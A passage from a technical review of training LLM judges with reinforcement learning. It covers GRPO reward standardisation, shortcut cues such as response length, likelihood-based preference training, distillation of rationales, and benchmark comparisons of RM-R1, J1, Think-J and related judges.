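Changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 multiplies them by $a = 2$ and adds $b = -1$. With six correct rollouts out of eight, the average becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, so the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73. Whitehouse and colleagues saw differences of up to six points between J1 runs that gave wrong verdicts 0 and runs that gave them −1. If every rollout in those runs was either right or wrong, the differences must have come from chance. Without the division by the standard deviation, the −1/+1 rule would double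 every advantage, which acts much like a higher learning rate combined with a weaker KL penalty.

The two rules can differ once there are three possible rewards. In the RM-R1 runs with a format reward, a rollout could earn 2, 1 or 0. When all rollouts in a group have the right format, only 2 and 1 remain, and the advantages are the same as for 1 and 0. The format reward therefore stops affecting the update once the judge has learned the format.

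Raychev and colleagues found that their bonus, designed to reduce position bias, cancelled in the same way. Their judge was given each pair in both orders, with eight rollouts per order. If the majority was right in both orders, every correct rollout earned 2 instead of 1. Within one group, this doubles all the correct rewards and leaves the wrong ones at zero. The average and standard deviation therefore double too, and the advantages stay the same except for a tiny effect from the constant that prevents division by zero. For this reason, Raychev and colleagues don't attribute any of their judge's improvement to the bonus.

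The cancellation requires a positive multiplier that applies to every correct rollout in the group. J1's consistency reward, which did reduce flipped verdicts, doesn't meet this condition, because a correct verdict gets no reward if the judge is wrong when the two responses are swapped.

Standardising can also inflate small differences. Suppose every rollout in a JudgeLRM group ranks the two responses correctly, but half receive a reward of 3.8 and half 3.6. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a group where half the verdicts are wrong. A bonus that looks minor in the reward formula can therefore dominate the update on pairs the judge already ranks correctly.

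### Careful comparison against a shortcut

Whether the reward encourages good reasoning depends on how often good reasoning leads to the labelled verdict, compared with the alternatives. Imagine a judge that has two ways of reaching a verdict. In a share $c$ of its rollouts it compares the responses carefully, which matches the label with probability $\alpha$. In the rest it picks the longer response, which matches with probability $\beta$. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, analysed the equivalent case for mathematics, with sound and unsound reasoning. The average reward is $\mu = c\alpha + (1-c)\beta$, and in a large group the average advantages are

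$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{comparison}] = \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{length}] = -\frac{c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

with $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The sign depends only on whether $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The numbers below are an illustration, not measurements, and assume that the judge uses each method half the time.

| Training labels | Comparison matches | Length matches | Advantage of comparison | Advantage of length |
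|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | 90% | 70% | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| The same labels, 20% flipped at random | 74% | 62% | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Length predicts the label equally well | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Length always predicts the label | 90% | 100% | −0.23 | +0.23 |

In the first row, training favours careful comparison even though no one has checked the rationales. Random label noise reduces this advantage but doesn't reverse it. With 20% of labels flipped, comparison matches the label in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. In the third row, both methods earn the same reward, so training favours neither. In the last row, training teaches the judge to stop comparing. In part of the Skywork collection, a marker that appeared only in rejected responses was a perfect cue of this kind.

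Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ because pretraining has taught models that sound reasoning tends to lead to correct answers. This is plausible in mathematics, but a judge's lucky guesses narrow the gap between the two. If sound reasoning always gave the right answer and was used half the time, its advantage would be 1.00 in mathematics, assuming unsound reasoning always failed, but only 0.58 for a judge that guessed the rest of the time. A shortcut that was right more often than guessing would reduce the advantage further.

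Training favours one method over the other only on pairs where they disagree. Suppose each method always gives the same verdict on a given pair, and the two make their mistakes independently. If comparison is right on 90% of pairs and length on 70%, comparison alone is right on 27% and length alone on 7%. On the remaining 66%, all rollouts earn the same reward. A trainer can favour comparison more strongly by adding pairs in which the longer response is worse. This may be why RM-R1's training data include 8,504 pairs from a collection that Chen and colleagues list under length bias.

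An appendix to *RM-R1* argues formally that reinforcement learning discourages shortcuts more strongly than imitation does. It contrasts a "robust" feature with a "trivial" one that usually agrees with it. Imitation data contain only good examples, in which the two features seldom disagree, so a model loses little by relying on the trivial one. Reinforcement learning also covers cases in which the trivial feature fails, so a model that relies on it loses more reward. But the proof defines the correct label as whatever the robust feature indicates, so it no longer holds if the annotators themselves favoured longer answers. A judge's rollouts also supply new rationales but no new pairs, so they can expose a shortcut only if the training set already contains pairs on which the shortcut fails.

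The judge also has to compare responses carefully at least occasionally, because the update can only reinforce what appears in a rollout. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that a model can't improve from its own correct answers if it never produces any. But a judge will always produce some correct verdicts by luck, so a rising reward doesn't show that it has ever made a sound comparison.

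Some reasoning that looks new may be reasoning the model could already do and now uses more often. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without long thinking. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version on mathematics with thinking switched off, and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. The original model already scored 74% with thinking switched on. When the researchers reset the small part of the trained model's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes, 75% of the gain disappeared. They didn't test judging, but trainers often build judges on models of this kind, so the same could happen there.

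### Preferences as probabilities

The outcome reward treats a preference as a fact, so a verdict is either right or wrong. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that preferences are probabilistic and that training should fit their probabilities, as scalar reward models do.

Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer response A, each label records one annotator's choice, and the judge picks A with probability $q$. Under the 1/0 rule, the judge's average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest when it always picks A. Its average log-likelihood, $0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q)$, is highest at $q = 0.7$. Training on rewards therefore teaches the judge which response most people prefer, while training on likelihood also teaches it how large the majority is. The size of the majority isn't needed to choose the better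 response, but it would help in setting a policy's reward, because it distinguishes a nearly unanimous preference from one that is close to even.

Davis and Recht showed that several training methods maximise different increasing functions of the probability of a correct answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the probability itself, GRPO uses roughly the arcsine of its square root, and a method that trains only on correct answers uses roughly its logarithm. They note that a sufficiently flexible model would learn to answer every question correctly under all of these. But this assumes that each question has a fixed set of correct answers. When annotators disagree, as in the example, training with the logarithm leads the model to give the majority's answer 70% of the time, while the other two functions lead it to give that answer 100% of the time.

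Feng and colleagues build their likelihood from a judge that looks at one response at a time. It writes a rationale $o$ about response $y$, and the program then appends a question such as "Is this response good?" The judge doesn't write an answer. Instead, the program reads off the probability $\pi(a \mid y, o)$ that its next word would be "Yes", here written $a$. The preference data contain no rationales, so the rationale is a latent variable, meaning one that affects the outcome but that nobody has recorded. The probability of "Yes" for a response is therefore an average over all the rationales the judge might write:

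$$p^+ = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\pi(a \mid y^+, o)\big], \qquad p^- = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\pi(a \mid y^-, o)\big]$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. If $\log p$ serves as the score in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the recorded preference is

$$P = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

and the loss is $\ell = -\log P = -\log p^+ + \log(p^+ + p^-)$. A common way to handle latent variables is to replace the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger and so gives a safe bound. That works for the first term of the loss but not for the second, which has the opposite sign. Feng and colleagues instead differentiate the loss directly. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

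$$\nabla \ell = -\nabla\log p^+ + \frac{p^+\nabla\log p^+ + p^-\nabla\log p^-}{p^+ + p^-} = -\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\Big(\nabla\log p^+ - \nabla\log p^-\Big)$$

The fraction in front equals $1 - P$, the probability the judge currently gives to the wrong preference. Feng and colleagues call it the misalignment weight. It is close to 1 when the judge strongly favours the rejected response and close to 0 when it already agrees with the label. (Their printed formula for estimating it has $p^+$ on top, evidently a misprint.)

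The gradients in the brackets also involve averages over all possible rationales, so they have to be estimated from samples. With $n$ sampled rationales for a response,

$$\nabla \log p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big(\nabla\log\pi(a \mid y, o_i) + \nabla\log\pi(o_i \mid y)\Big), \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a \mid y, o_i)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid y, o_j)}$$

The first part trains the "Yes" answer and the second trains the rationale. Feng and colleagues sample four rationales per response. Suppose the preferred response's rationales lead to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rejected response's with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.25, so $P$ is two thirds and the misalignment weight is one third. The preferred response's rationales have weights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, so the update reinforces the first one most. The signs reverse for the rejected response,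 so the update most strongly discourages the rationale that made "Yes" most likely. If the averages were swapped, the misalignment weight would be two thirds and the whole update would be twice as strong.

In practice, Feng and colleagues train the rationales with GRPO's formula, using the weights $w_i$ as rewards. The misalignment weight has to be applied after the standardising step, or it would cancel as Raychev and colleagues' bonus does. It evidently doesn't cancel, since removing it lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge's score on pairs of mathematics solutions by 19.5 points.

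### Easy and hard pairs

GRPO does not weight every pair equally, so Feng and colleagues are not quite right that earlier methods do. They see the misalignment weight as what those methods lack. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training objectives by the weight they put on an increase in $p$, the judge's probability of matching the label. The weight is 1 for the plain average reward, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO with large groups, and $1/p$ for the log-likelihood.

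It is easier to compare the objectives by how hard they push on the judge's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In a simplified model with one adjustable number per pair, the pushes are as follows:

| Objective | Push | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 90% | $p$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (no division by $\sigma$) | $p(1-p)$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, large groups | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
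| Log-likelihood | $1-p$ | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last row is also the misalignment weight, with $P$ in place of $p$. GRPO's push varies between pairs, but it is equally strong on a pair the judge nearly always gets wrong and one it nearly always gets right. Likelihood training pushes nine times as hard on the first. Dividing by the standard deviation shifts some of GRPO's push from pairs of medium difficulty to very easy and very hard ones. The shift is smaller with realistic group sizes, because very easy and very hard pairs often produce unanimous groups. When the judge is right 99% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous 92% of the time, and GRPO's average push falls from 0.10 to about 0.03.

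Giving hard pairs more weight in training helps only if their labels are right. A competent judge will rarely agree with a wrong label, so likelihood training gives the most weight to pairs that an annotator mislabeled. GRPO reduces this problem somewhat, and a filter like the one in *RIGHTDIFF* removes many of the mislabeled pairs.

A judge that names a winner can be trained on likelihood too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also treats the reasoning as a latent variable. Its only change to GRPO is to divide each reward's difference from the group average by that average instead of by the standard deviation. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the advantages become +3 for correct rollouts and −1 for incorrect ones, and with six they become +0.33 and −1. This requires the 1/0 rule, because under −1/+1 an evenly split group would average zero and the division would be undefined.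 The method matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the paper doesn't test it on preference pairs.

The choice of weighting may matter little in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several variants on school mathematics with a one-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, standard GRPO reached 52.6%, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The difference between the methods was no larger than the variation between runs.

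None of these weightings depends on whether a rationale is sound. In Feng and colleagues' method, a rationale that praises the preferred response for its length gets a large weight if it makes "Yes" more likely, and one that correctly identifies the response's only flaw gets a small weight.

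## What the judge learns before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce reasoning that appears in the judge's rollouts, so it matters how the judge reasons when training starts. Developers can influence this by prescribing steps in the prompt or by distillation, where the judge first learns to imitate a stronger model's rationales. RM-R1 uses both, and Chen and colleagues measured how much each contributes.

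### How RM-R1 gets its first rationales

Chen and colleagues used about 8,700 preference pairs, or 12% of their data, for distillation and about 64,000 for reinforcement learning. They first gave the 8,700 pairs to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with RM-R1's own prompt, which divides tasks into chat and reasoning. For chat tasks, the judge writes a weighted rubric (a list of criteria), and for reasoning tasks, it first solves the problem. It must also support its comparison with marked quotations or summaries.

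About a quarter of Claude's rationales were wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts. For these, OpenAI's o3 received the faulty rationale and the correct verdict, and wrote a new rationale that led to that verdict. The researchers used Claude first because it handled easier tasks well and accounted for safety. o3 was better on hard tasks but tended to favor helpfulness over safety.

The judge then learns to reproduce these texts by minimising

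$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)}\ \sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the judge's input and $y$ is the rationale followed by the labelled verdict. Every token of the rationale has its own term in the sum, so the judge gets direct training in which criteria to choose. An outcome reward provides no such training, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. However, the distillation loss measures only how closely the judge follows the example, not whether the example is sound. Roughly 2,200 of the examples came from a model that already knew the answer, and these may teach the judge to defend a verdict rather than to find one.

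Other versions of RM-R1 skip this stage and use a plain prompt with no rubrics, because they start from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples from R1. At 32 billion parameters, the two versions average almost the same over three benchmarks (81.5% and 81.2%). The version trained on R1's outputs scores 91.8% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, against 80.2% for the version that imitated Claude and o3, but it scores lower on RMB, which uses everyday scenarios (69.8% against 73.0%). The effects of the earlier training evidently persist through reinforcement learning.

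### What each stage adds

To separate the contributions, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in several ways and tested each version on RewardBench. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
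| The same, with rubrics in the prompt | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, with rubrics and task sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone supplies 3.7 of the 5.6 points by which RM-R1 outscores the untrained model. The more detailed prompt adds 1.3 points and distillation adds 0.6. Given the number of test pairs, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so the gain from distillation could be chance. The RM-R1 paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, which is fair only in the sense that the full recipe scored slightly higher.

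Distillation also didn't help in every category. Reasoning accuracy fell from 96.3% to 95.2%, although Chen and colleagues say the benefits extended to all categories. Most of the gain came from ordinary chat, where accuracy rose by three points, or about 11 of 358 pairs. This mainly made up for a loss during reinforcement learning, since the untrained model had scored 95.8% on ordinary chat. Reinforcement learning with the plain prompt raised accuracy by 7.2 points on hard chat and 8.1 points on reasoning, which is more than the slight improvement they describe.

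The gain credited to a stage also depends on the order in which the stages are added. Distillation without reinforcement learning reached 89.0%, 3.2 points above the untrained model. If distillation adds much less to a judge that also gets reinforcement learning, the judge must learn some of the same things from both stages.

Think-J allows the same comparison with far fewer examples. Huang and colleagues started from 10,000 pairs and kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. After merging near-duplicates and filtering for accurate labels, they had 707 pairs. They shortened rationales written by DeepSeek-R1 and trained the judge to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning.

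Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without distillation in a more artificial setting. They trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores from 0 to 9 that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to single responses. The larger model also generated the rationales for distillation. The table compares the three projects, and its last two rows give agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

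| Judge | Untrained | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 32B (RewardBench) | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Think-J, Llama 3 8B (RewardBench) | 68.8 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B (agreement) | – | – | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 8B (agreement) | – | – | 86.0 | 89.3 |

Reinforcement learning alone beats distillation alone in both projects that tried each, and combining them always works best. Chen and colleagues expect distillation to matter most for small models, which rarely write good chat rubrics on their own. Their comparison used a 32-billion-parameter model, so it can't test this. The larger gain for Llama 3 8B fits their explanation, but in the Qwen3 experiments the bigger model gained more.

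All of these comparisons are confounded. The RM-R1 runs without distillation had a format reward that the full version lacked. In the Qwen3 experiments, gpt-oss-120b wrote both the labels and the rationales, so the rationales show how it reached the labels, which probably favours distillation. Untrained Llama scored 68.8% when it gave its verdict directly but only 58.8% when Huang and colleagues asked it to reason first, so part of what it learned in training may have been how to write a rationale without harming its verdict.

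The quality of the examples matters too. Think-J's judges did much worse when they learned from rationales by DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, than from rationales by R1. Liu and colleagues varied how long gpt-oss-120b reasoned before scoring. Judges that imitated its low, medium and high settings wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens and reached agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. But longer examples aren't always better. Llama scored 74.2% on RewardBench after training on the 1,000 pairs with the longest rationales in a random sample from Skywork, and 75.4% after training on a random 1,000. The longest rationales were often about code or mathematics, which made the set less varied.

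Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after distillation helped mainly by improving formatting. Their distilled judges produced malformed output, such as endless repetition, 5 to 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning cut this to less than 1%.

Huang and colleagues also tried a substitute for reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts. They trained a second model, the critic, on the same 707 examples but included the verdict in its input, so it learned to argue for whichever response it was told was better. The critic then argued for the response the judge had rejected. Its argument served as an example to avoid if the judge had been right, and as an example to follow if the judge had been wrong. Training on these contrasts brought Llama to 83.2%, close to the 84.1% from GRPO. Since arguments written to support a given verdict worked nearly as well as the judge's own successful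 rollouts, higher accuracy is poor evidence that a judge's reasoning led it to the verdict.

### Training dynamics and the sickle-cell example

Distillation may also make reinforcement learning more stable. Chen and colleagues tracked two runs with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Without distillation, the rationales grew steadily longer, and the reward dropped sharply near the end. With distillation, the rationales started long, got shorter, and then lengthened again, while the reward rose smoothly.

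The drop in training reward looks more like a breakdown of the optimisation than overfitting, which they suggest as a possible cause. A model that overfits usually keeps earning high rewards in training and does worse on new data. Because the reward in the run without distillation also depended on format, the judge may have picked the better response less often, or may only have broken the format more often.

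Skipping distillation doesn't always cause such trouble. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 without it, and the reward for their pairwise judges rose steadily before levelling off. For most of these judges, rationale length stabilized at around 500 tokens.

Chen and colleagues show how distillation changes a judge's reasoning by comparing two 14-billion-parameter judges on a request for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A lists eleven symptoms without explanation, while Response B lists seven and explains each. The judge without distillation gave relevance a weight of 40%, and comprehensiveness and clarity 30% each. It chose A, citing its wide range of symptoms. RM-R1, the distilled judge, gave accuracy the highest weight, criticized the inclusion of skin lesions and vision loss as not typical of the disease, and chose B, the response labeled correct.

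RM-R1's rubric is clearly better suited to a medical question, and its verdict matches the label, but some of its reasons for preferring Response B are wrong. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, so vision loss is a reasonable entry in Response A's list. A also lists jaundice and swollen hands and feet, both well-known signs that B leaves out. B's main advantage is that it describes the pain the disease causes in the limbs, back and abdomen. RM-R1 quotes this along with the rest of B's list, but doesn't single it out as a reason to prefer B.

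Chen and colleagues attribute RM-R1's better rubrics to knowledge gained in distillation. A single example they picked themselves can illustrate this but not establish it. They would need to compare rubrics from both judges over many prompts, ideally with graders who didn't know which judge wrote which.

### Training without a teacher

J1 shows that a judge can do well without distillation. Whitehouse and colleagues compared it with Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 of R1's outputs, starting from the same base models. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 85.7% on RewardBench and the distilled model scored 73.7%. At 70 billion, the scores were 93.3% and 86.9%. But R1's outputs were general reasoning, not comparisons of responses, and the distilled models had no training on preference pairs. The comparison therefore shows that practice at judging improves a judge more than general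 practice at reasoning, but not whether J1 would have gained from imitating good judgements first.

J1's rationales contain evaluation criteria, reference answers and rechecks of the responses, which Whitehouse and colleagues describe as habits the model learned. But most of these steps are already in the prompt, so the reward may not have produced them. The exact wording of the prompt mattered little. With a prompt to plan the evaluation and then carry it out, the judge scored 85.8% on RewardBench and 58.9% on PPE Correctness, compared with 85.7% and 59.2% with the default prompt.

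A judge can also learn from examples it generates itself. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges that can write and run Python code, which can settle some questions outright, such as how many words a response contains. One version first imitated about 10,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, began directly with reinforcement learning. It then judged each training prompt four times, and the researchers kept at most one rationale per prompt, chosen from those with the right verdict, the right format and working code. They used these rationales for supervised training of the original model, applied reinforcement learning again, and repeated the cycle. TIR-Judge-Zero matched the version trained on Gemini's examples overall and beat it by 1.2% at 4 billion parameters.

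An informal experiment suggests how such a judge may begin. In *GRPO Judge Experiments*, the blogger kalomaze trained Qwen2.5 models to tell an original text from a copy that another model had subtly corrupted. The models started at or slightly below chance, and the 7-billion-parameter version improved much faster than the smaller ones. The highest-rewarded rationales followed a template, with stock phrases such as "Additionally" to reinforce a confident verdict. The experiment also rewarded notes for being about 128 tokens long, which may have encouraged the template.

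### Breadth, depth and separate rubrics

RM-R1's prompt is based on the assumption that chat and reasoning tasks call for different kinds of rationale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Length Scaling* by changing the examples a judge imitates. They used a language model to break ordinary rationales into units, each with a principle, a judgement and a verdict on that point. To make "breadth" rationales, which cover more principles, they merged units from several rationales for the same pair of responses. To make "depth" rationales, they had a model solve the problem first, then rewrote up to three judgements using the solution.

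Each style can miss errors that the other catches. In one example, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one of the responses is in English. The breadth judge flagged the wrong language, while the depth judge focused on the history and missed it. In a chemistry question, the depth judge worked out the answer and found the error, while the breadth judge preferred the wrong response because it discussed more of the options.

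The researchers trained four versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on 9,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 21,000 pairs, rewarding only the verdict. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the preference and correctness parts of five benchmarks.

| Style of examples | Preference, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after imitation | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
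|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

After imitation, the breadth judge is better on preferences and the depth judge on correctness. After reinforcement learning, the depth judge has caught up on preferences, but the breadth judge still trails by six points on correctness. Solving the problem first, as the depth judge does, therefore seems the safer approach if a judge can have only one. Length doesn't explain the results, since the breadth judge wrote the longest rationales, averaging 824 tokens against 702 for the depth judge.

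Another approach is to have a separate model write the rubric. In Rubric-ARM, from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, one Qwen3-8B model writes criteria from the prompt alone, and a second applies them to the two responses. Because the first model isn't given the responses, it can't tailor the criteria to one of them, as a judge like RM-R1 could. For a prompt that asks whether a thumb war is violent, it wrote a firm rule that the response must be about thumb wars. The judge then rejected a response about armed conflict that JudgeLRM had preferred.

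Rubric-ARM first trains two models, a rubric writer and a judge, to imitate synthetic examples, then alternates between them in reinforcement learning. The judge is rewarded for correct verdicts and proper format while the rubrics stay fixed. The rubric writer is then rewarded when its rubric leads a fixed judge to the correct verdict. Untrained Qwen3-8B models in the two roles averaged 58.9% over ten tests, an earlier system with only the supervised stage averaged 70.1%, and Rubric-ARM reached 74.8%. Imitation accounts for most of the improvement, although there is no run with reinforcement learning alone to compare.

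Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered the average to 72.4%. The researchers had predicted a drop because the rubric writer's reward is noisier while the judge is still unreliable. But about 70% of the drop comes from one test of precise instruction-following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. On the other nine tests, the training order changed the score by less than a point on average.

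### A new skill or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning might teach a judge to make comparisons it couldn't make before, or only to make the right kind of comparison more often. Zhang and colleagues have direct evidence of the second. Their mixed judge used the intended style for the task 73% of the time after imitation and 95% of the time after reinforcement learning, which never rewarded the style. They identified the style from signs such as the number of principles and set phrases, so these figures describe the form of the rationales, not their soundness.

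Better matching of style to task probably explains only a small part of the judge's gain. After imitation, the depth judge was 2.6 points more accurate than the breadth judge on correctness tasks. If 22% of rationales switched from the wrong style to the right one, accuracy would rise by about 0.6 points, but it rose by 5.2. The same estimate for preference tasks is 0.7 points, against an actual gain of 2.6. These estimates are rough, because the judge may have switched styles on just the pairs where style matters most. The rest of the gain could come from new skill, fewer malformed answers, or a closer fit to the annotators' tastes.

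In the Rubric-ARM comparison, untrained models that were told to write and apply rubrics scored 16 points below the trained ones. So telling a judge which habits to use wasn't enough to match training, although the untrained models may have had the necessary skill and used it unreliably.

A better test would sample many rationales from the judge before training and check how often they identify the reason one response is better. In mathematics, researchers can check whether a model solves a problem at least once in eight attempts. That check is uninformative for a choice between two responses, because random guessing would pass it 99.6% of the time. Pairs of programs in which one has an inserted bug would suit the test, because the deciding reason is known in advance. If the untrained judge points to the bug in one rationale out of twenty and the trained judge does so in fifteen out of twenty,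 training has made an existing skill more reliable. If the untrained judge never finds the bug in hundreds of attempts and the trained judge regularly does, training has probably added something new.

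## Whether the training makes verdicts more accurate

Training a judge with reinforcement learning nearly always raises its agreement with preference labels. This is weak evidence for the method, because most training on preference pairs has the same effect. A better test is to compare the judge with a model trained more simply on the same labels, such as a scalar reward model or an answer-only judge, which gives its verdict with no rationale. Reinforcement learning wins many of these comparisons, but its lead ranges from almost nothing to more than 18 points, and in one study it loses to a scalar model every time.

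### With and without a rationale

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same pairs as RM-R1, but only to output the letter of the better response. They also gave this answer-only training to a model already trained to imitate rationales from Claude and o3. They then repeated the comparison using only the pairs set aside for distillation. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
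|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | about 72,000 | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distillation, then answer-only | about 72,000 | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | about 72,000 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Answer-only | about 8,700 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distillation | about 8,700 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because both judges start from the same distilled model. Reinforcement learning leads by 0.2 points on RewardBench, which could easily be chance. It leads by 2.4 points on RM-Bench, but two J1 runs with equivalent reward rules differed by about as much on that benchmark, so one run of each method isn't enough to establish a gap of that size. The 7.6-point lead on RMB is much too large to be chance, because RMB has more than 25,000 test items. It also accounts for three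 quarters of the lead in the average score.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the main source of the RMB lead, though. Distillation alone reached 72.0% with an eighth of the data, and reinforcement learning added only one more point. Answer-only training lowered the same distilled model's score to 65.4%. Qwen2-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, general models not trained as judges, scored 72.3% and 73.8% on RMB. Answer-only training may therefore have damaged an ability the model already had, while RM-R1's training preserved it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's RMB score before any of this training would help settle the question.

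The comparison also changes two things at once, because the answer-only judges learned by imitating labels and wrote no rationale when tested, whereas RM-R1 learned from rewards and wrote one. Comparing RM-R1 with an answer-only judge trained by reinforcement learning would separate the effect of the rationale from that of the training method.

### Fresh rollouts and fixed examples

J1 can be compared with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that also writes rationales. Several of J1's developers had built EvalPlanner, which learned from the same 22,000 constructed pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of texts, making one more likely and the other less likely. For EvalPlanner, the two texts were a judgement that reached the right verdict and one that reached the wrong verdict. EvalPlanner was trained in two rounds, each on a fixed set of examples, while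 GRPO keeps generating new rollouts as the judge changes.

Whitehouse and colleagues report the following scores. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval count a pair only if the judge is right in both orders.

| Benchmark | Llama 8B, untrained | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B, untrained | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, overall | 55.5 | 54.1 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
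| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

At 8 billion parameters, J1 leads on every benchmark, and EvalPlanner, which is trained with DPO, does slightly worse than the untrained model on PPE and JudgeBench. At 70 billion, EvalPlanner improves almost as much as J1. It gains 12.6 points on RM-Bench, compared with J1's 13.2, and it is half a point ahead on RewardBench, even though Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to report. J1 leads by about twelve pairs on JudgeBench and eight on FollowBenchEval. Its 1.7-point lead on PPE is more convincing because PPE has nearly 23,000 pairs.

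Reinforcement learning therefore improved on DPO considerably for the smaller judge but only a little for the larger one. One possible reason is that a small model's early rationales are poor, so it gains more from replacing them with better ones as it learns.

### Judging stories

The largest gain comes from creative writing. Raychev and colleagues trained judges to choose between pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt. They compared four versions of Qwen3 4B:

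| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own rationales that reached the right verdict | 60.7% |
| Imitating rationales from Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

The second row matches a 2024 result from Mahan and colleagues, whose similar method also left accuracy almost unchanged. Many of the rationales that reached the right verdict probably did so by luck. GRPO also uses the rollouts that fail.

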